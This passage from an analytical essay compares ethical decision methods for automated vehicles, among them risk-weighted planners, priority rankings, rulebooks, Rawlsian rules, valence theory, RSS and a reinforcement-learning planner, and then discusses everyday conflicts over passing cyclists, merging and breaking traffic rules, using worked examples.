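Another part of the responsibility term is also worth keeping. The planner gives people in motor vehicles a small discount however they behave, depending on the vehicle's mass, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The car can estimate mass, and the discount fits Kauppinen's view that choosing to use a vehicle makes a person partly liable for its dangers. The discount can also change decisions. In the overtaking example, a 10% discount for both people in cars lowers the close pass's total from 13 to 12.9 and the wide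 pass's from 13.8 to 12.7. The wide pass then has the lower total, so the planner protects the cyclist even without an equality term.

### From simulation to the road

The published results for the Munich planner all come from simulation. TUM announced in February 2023 that the group would test the software on the road in EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van with a safety driver. The test was still only planned when Geisslinger submitted the thesis that October, and no road-test results appear to have been published since.

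Speed was one obstacle. The planner should produce a new trajectory every 100 milliseconds, but on a single laptop processor core the prototype needed 107 milliseconds just to predict the movements of five road users and calculate their reachable sets. Assessing risk and responsibility then added about 1.6 milliseconds for each candidate trajectory, more than doubling the planning time. The ethical formula accounted for only about 0.1% of this added work, so a firm that already estimates everyone's risk could use the formula with almost no extra computing time. Faster code and parallel processing should make the planner fast enough.

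Real traffic would test how other road users react to the car, which the simulation could not. Drivers would brake for a cautious car, which should make strict limits more useful, and some pedestrians might take advantage of its caution. Researchers could use a simulator with road users who react to study both effects, along with the responsibility term, before exposing anyone to a planner that gives their risk less weight.

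## Ranking people, setting limits or learning a penalty instead

A weighted formula lets a large enough benefit to some people outweigh a danger to someone else. Designers who dislike this can rank road users, compare only the person who fares worst under each option, or forbid certain manoeuvres. They can also keep a formula much like the Munich planner's but use it to train a neural network, which then drives without calculating it.

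### Putting one road user first

In 2020 Hong Wang and four colleagues published a planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces the collision risk to each in that order, as Li and Okhrin explain in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025). Mathematicians call such an order lexicographic because dictionaries sort words by their second letter only when the first letters match. If a cyclist ranks above an oncoming driver, the planner in its strict form compares the driver's risk on two trajectories only when both are equally safe for the cyclist.

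Suppose a designer ranks cyclists above people in vehicles. On one trajectory, the cyclist's risk is 3.0 per million and the oncoming driver's is 5 per million. On another, the risks are 2.9 and 50. (All the risk figures in these examples are invented.) The planner picks the second trajectory, which lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.1 per million and raises the driver's by 45. That 0.1 is probably smaller than the error in the estimate. The driver's risk would affect the choice only if the cyclist's estimated risk were exactly the same on both trajectories, which almost never happens.

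To fix this, the planner could treat differences in the cyclist's risk of up to 1 per million as ties, but this tolerance can leave it without a best option.

| Risk per million | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Oncoming driver | 9 | 6 | 3 |

B beats A because they count as tied on the cyclist's risk and B is safer for the driver. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because its risk to the cyclist is 1.6 per million lower. The planner can avoid this cycle by keeping every line within 1 per million of the lowest cyclist risk and then choosing the safest of those for the driver, which gives B. However, if a line with risks of 2.5 for the cyclist and 100 for the driver becomes available, the cut-off drops to 3.5 and B no longer qualifies. The car then switches from B to A, even though it doesn't take the new line.

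Delay causes a bigger problem. If the passenger's time ranks below everyone's safety, the car will stay behind the cyclist for as long as waiting is even slightly safer. The same ranking would also keep the car from leaving the depot, because any trip adds some risk.

### Ranking rules instead of people

Rulebooks, a method from robotics, solve part of this problem by ranking rules. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines a rule as a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with zero meaning compliance. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less. Trajectories that comply with a rule tie at zero, so lower-priority rules often determine which trajectory is better.

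A rulebook for the overtaking example from the previous section might have three rules, in this order:

1. Keep the cyclist's risk at or below 6 per million.
2. Keep everyone else's risk at or below 6 per million.
3. Lose as little time as possible.

The close pass breaks the top rule, because the cyclist's risk is 12. The wide pass and waiting comply with both limits, so the car chooses the faster one, the wide pass. If the limits were 5, the wide pass would break the second rule by 0.4 and the car would wait. The weakness of this arrangement is that the car will accept a risk of 5.9, just under the limit, instead of 1 to save a single second.

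Designers may also leave two rules unranked. They can easily rank avoiding a collision above using turn signals correctly, an example in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), but ranking a cyclist's limit against a driver's is harder. If they leave those two limits unranked and each remaining trajectory breaks one of them, the rulebook doesn't determine which trajectory to choose. The car must still act, so a tie-break elsewhere in the code makes the choice.

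The right order of rules can also depend on the vehicle. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that sorts driving rules into groups, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may outrank keeping to the correct side of the road. It also provides an algorithm that swaps the priorities of groups until the rulebook best matches people's judgements of sample trajectories. When this algorithm is used, the people who judged the samples set the priorities, so an auditor should ask who they were.

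### Protecting whoever is worst off

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben applies Rawls's maximin rule to crash dilemmas. The car estimates each person's chance of surviving each available action, then takes the action with the highest minimum chance. If actions tie, it compares their next-lowest chances, and if all the chances are equal, it picks at random.

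John Danaher, a legal scholar, describes a case in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits them, and each has a 5% chance of surviving, while the passenger has a 99% chance. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance and each pedestrian has a 99% chance. The car chooses the option with the higher minimum chance of survival, so it brakes and hits the pedestrians. This raises the minimum from 1% to 5%, but braking kills 3.8 people on average and swerving kills 1.0. If braking gave the pedestrians a 1% chance and swerving gave the passenger a 5% chance, the car would swerve.

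Leben replies, in Danaher's summary, that every moral rule gives counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently, and that this result may seem less odd to someone who doesn't know which of the five people they will be. The first point is fair, but a person with an equal chance of being any of the five would survive 24% of the time if the car brakes and 79% of the time if it swerves, so swerving is in their interest. Leben adopts Rawls's assumption that people in this position would use maximin. The economist John Harsanyi disputed that assumption in the 1970s, arguing that they would maximise their average prospects. *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling, 2018) also rejects the rule.

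The way the software breaks ties can also change whom the car hits. Suppose the car must hit either a group of four or one person, and anyone it hits has a 5% chance of survival while everyone else has 99%. The lowest chance is 5% either way, and Danaher describes the car as eliminating the tied value and comparing what remains. If the software deletes every 5% at once, only 99% remains on both sides, and the car picks at random between hitting four people and hitting one. If it deletes one person at a time, the next-lowest chance is 5% if the car hits the group and 99% if it hits the single person, so it hits the single person.

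Leben considers whether the rule would reward people for being fragile, such as those who go without protection. Danaher thinks such dilemmas are too rare for this to affect many people's behaviour. Leben also notes that a designer could add the years of healthy life each person has left, but that would conflict with the German and EU bans on weighting people by personal characteristics.

The rule works better in ordinary driving than in the dilemmas Leben wrote it for. In the overtaking example, it would make the car wait, or pass wide if it couldn't wait. The rule is still flawed because it ignores delay and the number of people affected. It would raise twenty people's risk from 1 to 5.3 to avoid leaving one person at 5.4.

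### Claims of different strength

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue that a machine can treat people wrongly without being capable of moral judgement. For example, a coffee machine that served young men but never old women would discriminate, although it has no concept of age or sex. They therefore consider it a mistake to give a car an imitation of moral reasoning. The designers, manufacturers and others responsible for the car hold the values and have to build limits on harm into its software.

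Ethical valence theory starts from the idea that every road user has a claim on how the car behaves. A claim is stronger if the person would suffer a worse injury. Designers then add a valence, an extra weight for features that the public considers morally important. They also choose a profile, a rule for deciding between claims that the car can't satisfy together. One profile, the "risk-averse altruist", protects the person with the highest valence unless this would put the passenger at severe risk.

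Suppose a collision is unavoidable. If the car brakes, the expected harm is 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.05 for the passenger. If it swerves, the expected harm is 0.05 for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the passenger. The designer's choice of profile and valence then determines whether the car brakes or swerves.

| Profile and valence | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest total harm, equal valences | Brakes (0.45 against 0.55) |
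| Lowest total harm, pedestrian counts double | Swerves (0.60 against 0.85) |
| Protect the pedestrian unless the passenger's expected harm exceeds 0.45 | Brakes, because swerving would mean 0.5 |

In ordinary driving, the planner adds up penalties for breaking the traffic code and for getting close to each road user. It weights each closeness penalty according to that person's valence, so the car slows down or moves away sooner for someone with a stronger claim. Once the planner predicts that every action will end in a collision, it stops counting progress and closeness and uses only expected harm and the valences.

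Evans and colleagues believe that a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once in normal conditions, and that claims conflict only in abnormal ones. That is right if people have a claim only to not being hit. If they have a claim to low risk, the claims of the cyclist and the car passenger on the country road conflict even in normal conditions. The group's own formula also implies conflicting claims in ordinary driving, since it weights closeness on every trip.

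The valences are the hardest part to defend. Evans and colleagues list age groups and genders among the possible criteria, but the German and EU bans rule these out when a risk to life is unavoidable. A firm could limit valences to types of road user, such as pedestrian or motorist, but would then lose the special protection for children that many people expect. Evans and colleagues also want valences to reflect public expectations but insist that they should not measure how popular somebody is, so someone has to decide which public preferences count as moral reasons and which as prejudice.

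The chapter offers several formulas for the crash itself, including a Rawlsian one, a sum of weighted harms, and an egalitarian one that multiplies each person's expected harm by a measure of inequality. If the software measures inequality as the spread of harm among the people involved, an action that gives everyone the same grave injury gets the best possible score, zero.

### Duties and safe distances

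A designer can treat a duty as a limit, so that the planner discards any trajectory that breaches it, however good it is otherwise. Evans and colleagues attach two duties to their Rawlsian formula. The car must keep obeying the traffic code even when a crash is unavoidable, because road users settle conflicting claims by the code, and anyone harmed when the car breaks it could fairly complain. The car must also not endanger people who had no part in creating the danger. For instance, it must not escape onto the pavement, because the people there may be unaware of the danger and did not choose to get involved.

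The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes has proposed a more flexible version based on the duty of care that drivers owe to other road users. If someone breaches that duty, for example by drifting into the car's lane, the car should try to avoid them. It may cross a lane line to do so, but it must not breach its duty to a third person.

Suppose a child runs out, and the car can either brake in its lane or mount the pavement, where a man is waiting for a bus. Braking gives the child a risk of 200 per million. Mounting the pavement cuts this to 50 but gives the man a risk of 20. That would lower the total from 200 to 70, but the duty not to endanger uninvolved people forbids it. Many people would agree with that result, though probably fewer if the man's risk were only 1 per million. If the duty were absolute, the car couldn't drive past the bus stop at all, since a tyre might burst. The duty therefore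 needs a threshold, and the designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The designer must also define who is uninvolved. On the country road, the lorry driver has nothing to do with the cyclist until the car moves out. A strict duty towards uninvolved people would rule out the wide line whenever a lorry is near, and the car would have to wait, which is sensible. But when Evans and colleagues discuss sharing harm equally, they count everyone in the driving environment as involved, which gives the lorry driver no special protection. Such gaps are common, and Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) observe in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* that it is exceedingly difficult to write sets of rules that are both general and effective.

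#### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the best-known attempt to turn drivers' duties into formulas. Under its five rules, a car must not hit the vehicle in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The following distance described earlier is a simplified version of one of its formulas. The full version allows for the possibility that the car is accelerating when the vehicle in front starts to brake:

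gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)²/(2 × own braking) − u²/(2 × braking of the vehicle in front)

In this formula, v is the car's speed, u the speed of the vehicle in front, t the reaction time and a the car's acceleration during that time. If both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, and the reaction time and braking rates are the same as before, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared raises the required gap from 11 to 13.6 metres. If another driver cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car must brake at a set minimum rate or harder until the gap is long enough again.

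These formulas are meant to keep the car from causing a collision, not to share risk fairly. Following distances of 14 and 30 metres both comply, so a planner could leave everybody the bare minimum on every trip. The formulas also don't specify how long a passenger should wait behind a cyclist. They depend on assumptions about how hard other people brake and how suddenly they move sideways. If a cyclist swerves more sharply than the designer assumed, the model does not hold the car responsible for the collision. For a child on a bicycle, this has the same drawback as the Munich planner's discount for rule-breakers.

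### Training a planner with a penalty for danger

Li and Okhrin built EthicAR, a system that learns by trial and error in a simulator and is rewarded for keeping up its speed, making progress and reaching its destination. A separate risk score multiplies the probability of a collision by its harm, using the Munich group's harm formula. Training aims to maximize the reward while keeping the average total risk score below a limit. The weight given to risk rises automatically when the score is above the limit and falls when it is below, so nobody has to set the trade-off between progress and danger by hand.

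Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so during training the cost is close to zero most of the time and the network has little to learn from. EthicAR therefore stores its experiences and more often replays those where its predictions of reward or cost were furthest from what happened. These tend to include the dangerous moments.

The researchers trained the system for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 traffic scenarios from Waymo's public dataset, recorded in six American cities, and tested it on 75 others. The table shows the average risk scores at the strictest of three cost limits. "Selfish" refers to the version that minimised only the car's own risk.

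| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No cost for danger | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Cost subtracted from the reward, with no limit | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| EthicAR without memory of earlier moments | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| EthicAR without the extra replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| EthicAR, selfish cost | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, full version | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The full version of EthicAR reduced the risk to others by 82% and the risk to the car by 65%, compared with the version that had no penalty for danger. Replaying dangerous moments seems to matter a great deal, since the risk to others more than doubled without it. In one scenario, with a cyclist ahead and congestion in the oncoming lane, EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist while three comparison versions tried to overtake. In another, EthicAR had the right of way but yielded to a car turning into its path, while two comparison versions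 crashed.

Li and Okhrin conclude that considering other people also protects the car itself, but the evidence is mixed. At the loosest limit, the selfish version had the lower risk to the car, 0.025 against 0.031. The scores also varied a lot. For example, the full version's score of 0.071 has a reported spread of 0.074. In November 2025 they revised the paper as *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* and reported 25 to 45% fewer conflicts on two benchmarks, at matched success rates.

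#### Whether the cost measures fairness

EthicAR's cost function gives equal weight to the Munich planner's terms for average risk, equality and worst harm. Its results show that total risk fell, but not whether the remaining risk was shared more fairly. They give only the risk to the car and the combined risk to everyone else, so they don't show how unequal the risks were or how cyclists fared compared with drivers. Nashed and colleagues explain that research on algorithmic fairness often compares how frequently a system fails different groups. The equality term's own effect is also unknown, because no version of EthicAR in the results drops that term alone.

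EthicAR sets the collision probability to zero if the car's planned path and the other person's expected path don't overlap. As the formulas are written, passing a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare therefore gets the same penalty as passing with 2 metres. That makes the penalty almost useless for deciding how much room to leave in ordinary driving. The paper also lists only one set of main coefficients for the harm formula, whereas the Munich group fitted separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles. If EthicAR applies one curve to everybody, it underestimates the harm to cyclists and pedestrians.

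The limit applies to the average total cost, so many quiet trips can offset a dangerous pass. By contrast, the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk applies to each person on each trajectory. The reward also contains value judgements. It deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, at any speed. It also deducts 15 for leaving the road, so driving onto an empty verge carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian.

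A car can also learn the penalty from people's choices. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of responses to 200 imminent collisions, and trained a reward on their answers. One version was meant to minimise casualties. Another, which the paper calls Kantian, required the car to keep its course, so the right answer was the same in every scenario and the network only had to learn a constant. This version was used mainly to check that the training worked. It is also a poor version of a duty, because it ignores whether the car could swerve safely.

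### How the methods compare

| Method | What an outsider can check | What the designer must set | What the car does when every option is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority order | The ranking | The ranking and a tolerance | Protects the top-ranked person at any cost to the others |
| Leben's rule | The whole rule | Survival estimates, but no weights | Protects the person with the lowest chance, however many others it hits |
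| Ethical valence theory | The valences and the profile | Valences, a profile and a threshold for severe harm | Switches to a separate rule based on expected harm |
| Duties and safe distances | Each limit and its assumptions | Reaction times, braking rates and who counts as uninvolved | Brakes, or needs a fallback if every action breaches a duty |
| EthicAR | The reward and cost formulas, but only tests reveal the behaviour | Weights, a cost limit and a new round of training for each change | Follows whatever habit it learned, with no separate procedure |

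Leben's rule needs the least tuning but gives the least acceptable results in a crash. EthicAR reduced risk substantially in simulation, but an engineer who wants it to leave cyclists more room has to change a formula, retrain the network and test whether the change worked.

A designer can also combine methods. For ordinary driving, the designer could reasonably discard every trajectory that breaks a legal distance or a risk limit, keep those whose highest individual risk is within a set tolerance of the lowest available, and then compare travel times. With a limit of 10 per million and a tolerance of 1, this would make the car in the overtaking example wait. The firm would also have to write down which limit to relax first when the car can't meet them all. Otherwise the choice may depend on the order in which an engineer happened to code the checks.

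## Handling everyday conflicts between safety, law, courtesy and delay

The constraints on an automated car's planning software often conflict in ordinary traffic. On a narrow road, a car that must leave a cyclist 1.5 metres and may not cross a solid line cannot pass, so the software must decide how long to wait and whether anything would justify crossing the line. Similar conflicts arise behind a delivery van, at the end of a closing lane, and in front of a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb. The risks are usually small, but a car meets such cases many times a day, and much of the burden it divides among road users is delay.

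### A cyclist and a double yellow line

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. All but one worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. Meaningful human control requires a car to respond to human reasons, and the researchers wanted to know which reasons those should be. They asked what a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects matter, and how these would change the plan.

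The experts' answers fell into 13 kinds of reason. Ten concern how the car drives: safety, the law, efficiency, comfort, fairness, courtesy, public acceptance, local custom, the environment and communication with other people. The other three concern monitoring the road and handing control back to a driver. The answers did not follow a simple pattern. For example, one expert wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it, but also to match the speed of surrounding traffic where keeping to the limit would be more dangerous.

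The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist going half the car's earlier speed. Double yellow lines prohibited crossing, the passenger was due at an important meeting, and the opposite lane was empty for the moment. The researchers asked what would happen next and why. Experts who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Five thought a human driver would take over and pass the cyclist.

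Some experts also volunteered what the car should do. At least six said it should overtake, because following for a long time would hold up traffic, stress the cyclist and frustrate the passenger. Only one, the specialist in law, said it should stay behind. The experts put safety first throughout, and tended to favour other aims when the law conflicted with them.

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) cites the interviews as showing that a clear majority of experts favour overtaking. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the interviewers asked only for a prediction on these questions and many of the 18 experts gave no recommendation. Putting safety first also doesn't settle whether to overtake, since one expert thought safety required staying behind the cyclist and another thought it required overtaking to keep traffic moving.

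Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. Where strict obedience to the law gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do what is practical, provided that safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, with carefully limited exceptions. The safety condition is hard to apply because overtaking in the oncoming lane always adds some risk. A strict reading forbids every such overtake, while a loose one lets a firm break the law to save its passengers time.

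### Scoring a path by the reasons of the people it affects

The same group turned this approach into a formula in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025), by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues. Each candidate path gets a score:

S = B × (w₁ × policymaker + w₂ × driver + w₃ × cyclist)

The weights add up to 1, and B is a penalty for uneven weights. Each person's score runs from 0 to 1 and is an average over the whole path. At any given moment:

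- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays in its lane, and e^(−0.2 × metres over the centre line) when it doesn't.
- The driver's score is 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, then e^(−0.2 × extra seconds).
- The cyclist's score multiplies two parts. One falls as e^(−0.2 × (8 − distance)) when the car is within 8 metres, and the other as e^(−0.2 × extra seconds) once it has been that close for more than 5 seconds.

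The thresholds come from a companion paper, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues. In that framework, the software looks for a new path whenever anyone's score drops below 0.7. The driver's score should fall to that level after about 11.8 seconds, since e^(−0.2 × 1.8) is 0.70. In the simulation, the car replanned at 11.5 seconds, crossed the line and reached its goal after 18 seconds. Without the new path, it stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds.

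The scoring paper compares four options for a vehicle behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest.

An example with the published constants and an invented path gives the same ranking. The car has been 6 metres behind the cyclist for 12 seconds, and the software scores the next 10 seconds. Overtaking takes four of those seconds, after which the car is well clear of the cyclist. Leaving a gap of 1 metre beside the cyclist puts the car half a metre over the line, and leaving 2 metres puts it 1.5 metres over.

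| Average score | Stay behind | Pass with 1 m | Pass with 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Driver | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Cyclist | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Widening the passing gap from 1 to 2 metres raises the cyclist's score by less than 0.004 and lowers the policymaker's by 0.07. The wider pass therefore scores higher overall only if the cyclist's weight is at least about 18 times the policymaker's. The extra metre has so little effect because the formula applies the same 8-metre threshold to a car behind the cyclist and a car beside them. Even at a distance of zero, the part of the score that depends on distance is 0.20. Other parts of the planner rule out collisions, but a designer shouldn't use this score to choose a passing gap.

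The formula also has a loophole. It counts the driver's impatience only within 12 metres of the cyclist, so if the car drops back to 13 metres and stays there, every score is 1. The car could follow at walking pace for an hour and everyone would still be scored as fully satisfied.

The penalty B is meant to keep a designer from ignoring anyone. It is 1 for equal weights and 0 if any weight is 0. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, Suryana and colleagues give 0.487, but their printed formula gives 0.40. Leaving out one division produces their figure. B depends only on the weights and multiplies every path's score by the same number, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the choice of path. B also gives almost no protection to a cyclist with a weight of 0.01.

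The general idea is still useful because a regulator could see whose interests a manoeuvre served without reading the firm's source code. Suryana and colleagues suggest using it this way in vehicle approval. But the measures need replacing. The cyclist's score should depend on how the sideways gap compares with the legal minimum, and the driver's on the time lost compared with a clear road. An oncoming driver needs a score too. At present the policymaker's score stands in for that driver's, and it falls by the same amount for a crossed line whether the road ahead is straight or disappears over a hill.

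### Who waits, and for how long

The driver's score covers one person's delay, but a car that holds back also delays everyone behind it. Suppose two queues merge into one lane and a car gets through every two seconds. An automated taxi heads one queue, with eight cars behind it. If the queues take turns, the taxi goes second. If it lets ten cars from the other queue go first, it goes eleventh, and all nine vehicles in its queue lose 18 seconds. That is 162 seconds in total, 144 of them lost by the cars behind the taxi. Drivers in the other queue gain the same 162 seconds in total, because the road carries the same number of cars either way.

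Total delay is therefore a poor test of fairness at a busy merge. *FairSCOSCA* (2026), a study of traffic lights along a main road, uses several measures. The longest wait shows how the worst-off driver fares, and the average wait shows how drivers do overall. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone waits equally long. Signals designed for the main flow can leave drivers from side roads waiting, and the study also compares these drivers with those who start on the main road. One of the new signal designs improved every fairness measure and narrowed the gap between the two groups. A designer needs all of these measures, because the Gini coefficient would be 0 even if everyone waited two minutes.

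People also care about the order of arrival. *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows* (2025) counts a "reversal" whenever vehicles cross a junction in a different order from the one they arrived in. Reversals can save time, for instance when one car waits briefly so that a tightly packed group can go through together. But the car that waits may have arrived first, and its passengers can't see the time saved.

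In *Fair and Safe* (2025), Shi, Kim and colleagues describe a controller that repeatedly chooses one automated car at a junction to follow its own plan while the others work around it. They report near-perfect fairness, no collisions and a shorter average delay in simulation. The controller bases each car's priority on its waiting time and recent turns. It then adjusts for inequality by subtracting 1.5 times the average amount by which other cars' priorities are higher, and 0.5 times the average amount by which they are lower. If two cars have priorities of 0.8 and 0.2, the adjusted priorities are 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 and 0.2 − 1.5 × 0.6 = −0.7, so the car that started at 0.8 still goes first. With these weights, the adjustment alone cannot change the order for any number of cars.

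Waiting time has a larger effect, but its count stops rising after ten steps of 0.05 seconds. A car that has waited one second therefore has the same waiting score as one that has waited a minute. This may not matter when turns change many times a second, but the count would have to keep rising on a street where a wait can last minutes.

The same delay can also matter more on a short trip than on a long one. One minute adds a third to a three-minute trip but a thirtieth to a half-hour one. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) examines delay within a coordinated fleet and accounts for trip length before comparing neighbourhoods. Otherwise, an area with many short trips might look badly treated only because its trips are short. A firm could do the same with its taxi records, though these would leave out other people the taxis delay.

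Counting vehicles can also mislead. The Streetsblog USA opinion article *We Must Price and Manage The Curb Before Robo-Taxis and Other AVs* (2026) cites research linking automated vehicles in American cities with about 6% more miles driven, partly because they travel empty between trips. If an empty taxi takes its turn ahead of a full bus, the people on the bus wait and no taxi passenger saves time. A planner that counted people instead of vehicles would let the bus go first, unless the taxi had a queue behind it.

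### Cars that always yield and cars that never do

In these junction studies, a controller or the signals can influence the order, but at most merges drivers work it out from how others behave. Other road users can easily learn what to expect from a fleet that behaves the same way every time. If its cars always give way, drivers will cut in front of them, and pedestrians may cross without waiting. The transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball predicted this in 2018, using game theory to argue that pedestrians could step out with impunity once they knew a car would stop. If the cars never give way, other drivers will learn to brake for them, and the fleet's passengers will get a faster trip by delaying people who had no say in it.

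Neither habit necessarily causes crashes, so collision statistics can miss both. A firm can look for them by recording how many cars its vehicle lets in at each merge and how hard the driver behind has to brake when the vehicle moves over. A vehicle that usually lets in one car and rarely makes anyone brake sharply is taking turns. Letting in an average of five cars suggests that other drivers are exploiting it, and frequent hard braking behind it suggests that it is forcing its way in.

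Taking turns works better between drivers, who are similarly protected and can do each other similar harm, than between a car and a pedestrian. A car can injure a pedestrian who misjudges what it will do, while a pedestrian who takes advantage of the car delays its passenger by a few seconds. The car should therefore sometimes let pedestrians take advantage of it at crossings, even if it does not let other drivers do so at merges.

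The car still needs a way to deal with a pedestrian who hesitates. One of the interviewed experts pointed out that people take slowing down as a sign that the car is yielding, so a car that slows and then speeds up again misleads them. The car should brake early, stop completely and wait. At a marked crossing, it should keep waiting while the person seems to want to cross. Elsewhere, it could move off at walking pace after several seconds and stop again if the person steps forward. Someone has to choose how long the car waits, and the wait should be long enough for a person with a walking frame.

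### Whether software may break a traffic rule

The legal specialist in the interviews thought, with good reason, that cars should follow traffic rules as programmed. A solid line often protects people the driver can't yet see, such as a motorcyclist beyond a bend, and an exception written into the software applies to every car in the fleet.

Tesla's test software made an exception to the stop-sign law by letting cars roll slowly through some all-way stops if they detected nobody nearby. In 2022, after talks with NHTSA, the company recalled almost 54,000 cars to remove the feature. It saved only time, and it relied on the car detecting everyone at the junction, even though pedestrian detectors tested in research miss children far more often than adults.

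Accountability was also weak until recently. California police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation because the law required a human driver to receive the ticket. Since July 2026, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. According to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Czech news report, the company must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 if somebody could have been hurt. The department can use the notice to restrict the vehicles, though it is not a fine.

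The opposing argument is that strict obedience to traffic rules can also harm people. Research cited in *CARE-Drive* found that cyclists feel less safe when a car follows them closely for about 20 seconds. A car that won't mount an empty kerb can hold up an ambulance. After a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked a street and an ambulance had to take another route. According to Centrum.cz, firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars in the emergency corridor. Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns* says officers moved the first car without much delay. Neither account establishes that a traffic rule kept the cars there, so the case is clearer support for improving how automated cars respond to emergencies than for letting them break rules.

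The cyclist case is weaker than it looks, because the car can lawfully drop back. This relieves the cyclist at once and delays the passenger very little, since the car was already travelling at the cyclist's speed.

Human approval doesn't resolve the dispute either, because remote assistants make mistakes, as in the school bus incident. But when a car is behind a van or a cyclist, there is time to request approval, which would at least add a second check on the exception.

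#### Leaving the judgement to a language model

Some developers want models that interpret both images and text to judge such cases. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues showed a similar double-line scene to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have since surpassed. When the researchers told the models only that they were making decisions for an automated vehicle, none crossed the line in 30 runs each. When the researchers added the 13 reasons from the interviews, with avoiding harm first, the largest model crossed in 20 of 30 runs. When they also told it to reason step by step, it crossed in all 30.

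They then added an oncoming car that would meet the overtaking one in 8.5 seconds. With the prompt they had judged best, the model overtook in 93% of runs when it could explain itself at length, and in none when it had to be brief. Long answers took nearly 20 seconds, more than twice the time available. The decision to enter the oncoming lane should not depend on how long the explanation can be, so this result alone would rule the model out for the job.

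Other details changed its decisions in ways that are hard to defend. In the researchers' statistical model, a car behind raised the baseline chance of overtaking from 12% to 35%, so a tailgater could lead the vehicle to cross the line. A passenger in a hurry lowered the chance to 6%. Time spent behind the cyclist made no clear difference, although it was one of the experts' main reasons for passing. The researchers had also picked the prompt partly because it reproduced the experts' preference for overtaking. The test therefore shows that a prompt can make a model break a rule, but gives little evidence about whether the model can tell when it should. Newer models may be more consistent, but a firm would have to repeat the test on its own model.

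### When an exception would be acceptable

In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Streetsblog USA, 2026), Gleb Tsipursky proposes that manufacturers list the situations in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary road conditions or people's safety. Manufacturers would then demonstrate what the vehicle does in each situation, including when its confidence drops. Remote staff would have defined powers, and the firm would log how they used them. This is better than leaving the car to improvise, but regulators would still need to decide which exceptions to accept.

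**The exception must make somebody safer.** The firm should compare it with the safest lawful option, which is usually to wait. Crossing the line is safer for a cyclist than squeezing past inside the lane, so a firm that used that comparison could claim a safety gain for almost any overtake. In the numerical overtaking example, waiting was safest for everyone, so crossing a line there would not meet this condition.

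**The exception must not endanger anyone new, including people the car can't see yet.** Suppose a car at 30 km/h passes a cyclist at 15 km/h and has to gain 25 metres on them. That takes six seconds, in which the car covers 50 metres and an oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h covers 83. The car therefore needs at least 133 metres of clear road, plus a margin. In the experts' video, the opposite lane was empty at that moment, which isn't enough to show that the car could pass safely. The firm also needs a numerical limit on the risk the exception may add for anyone.

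When a car departs from traffic law, it must log its reason. The record should name the rule it applied, the lawful alternative, the estimated risk to each person under both options, and the software version. The person at the firm responsible for that rule should review each one. The records can reveal a car that makes hundreds of exceptions a week, though they don't excuse a bad decision.

| Case | Safest lawful option | Who could be newly endangered | Result |
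|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a solid line to pass a moving cyclist | Drop back and follow | Oncoming road users | Usually fails, because waiting is safer |
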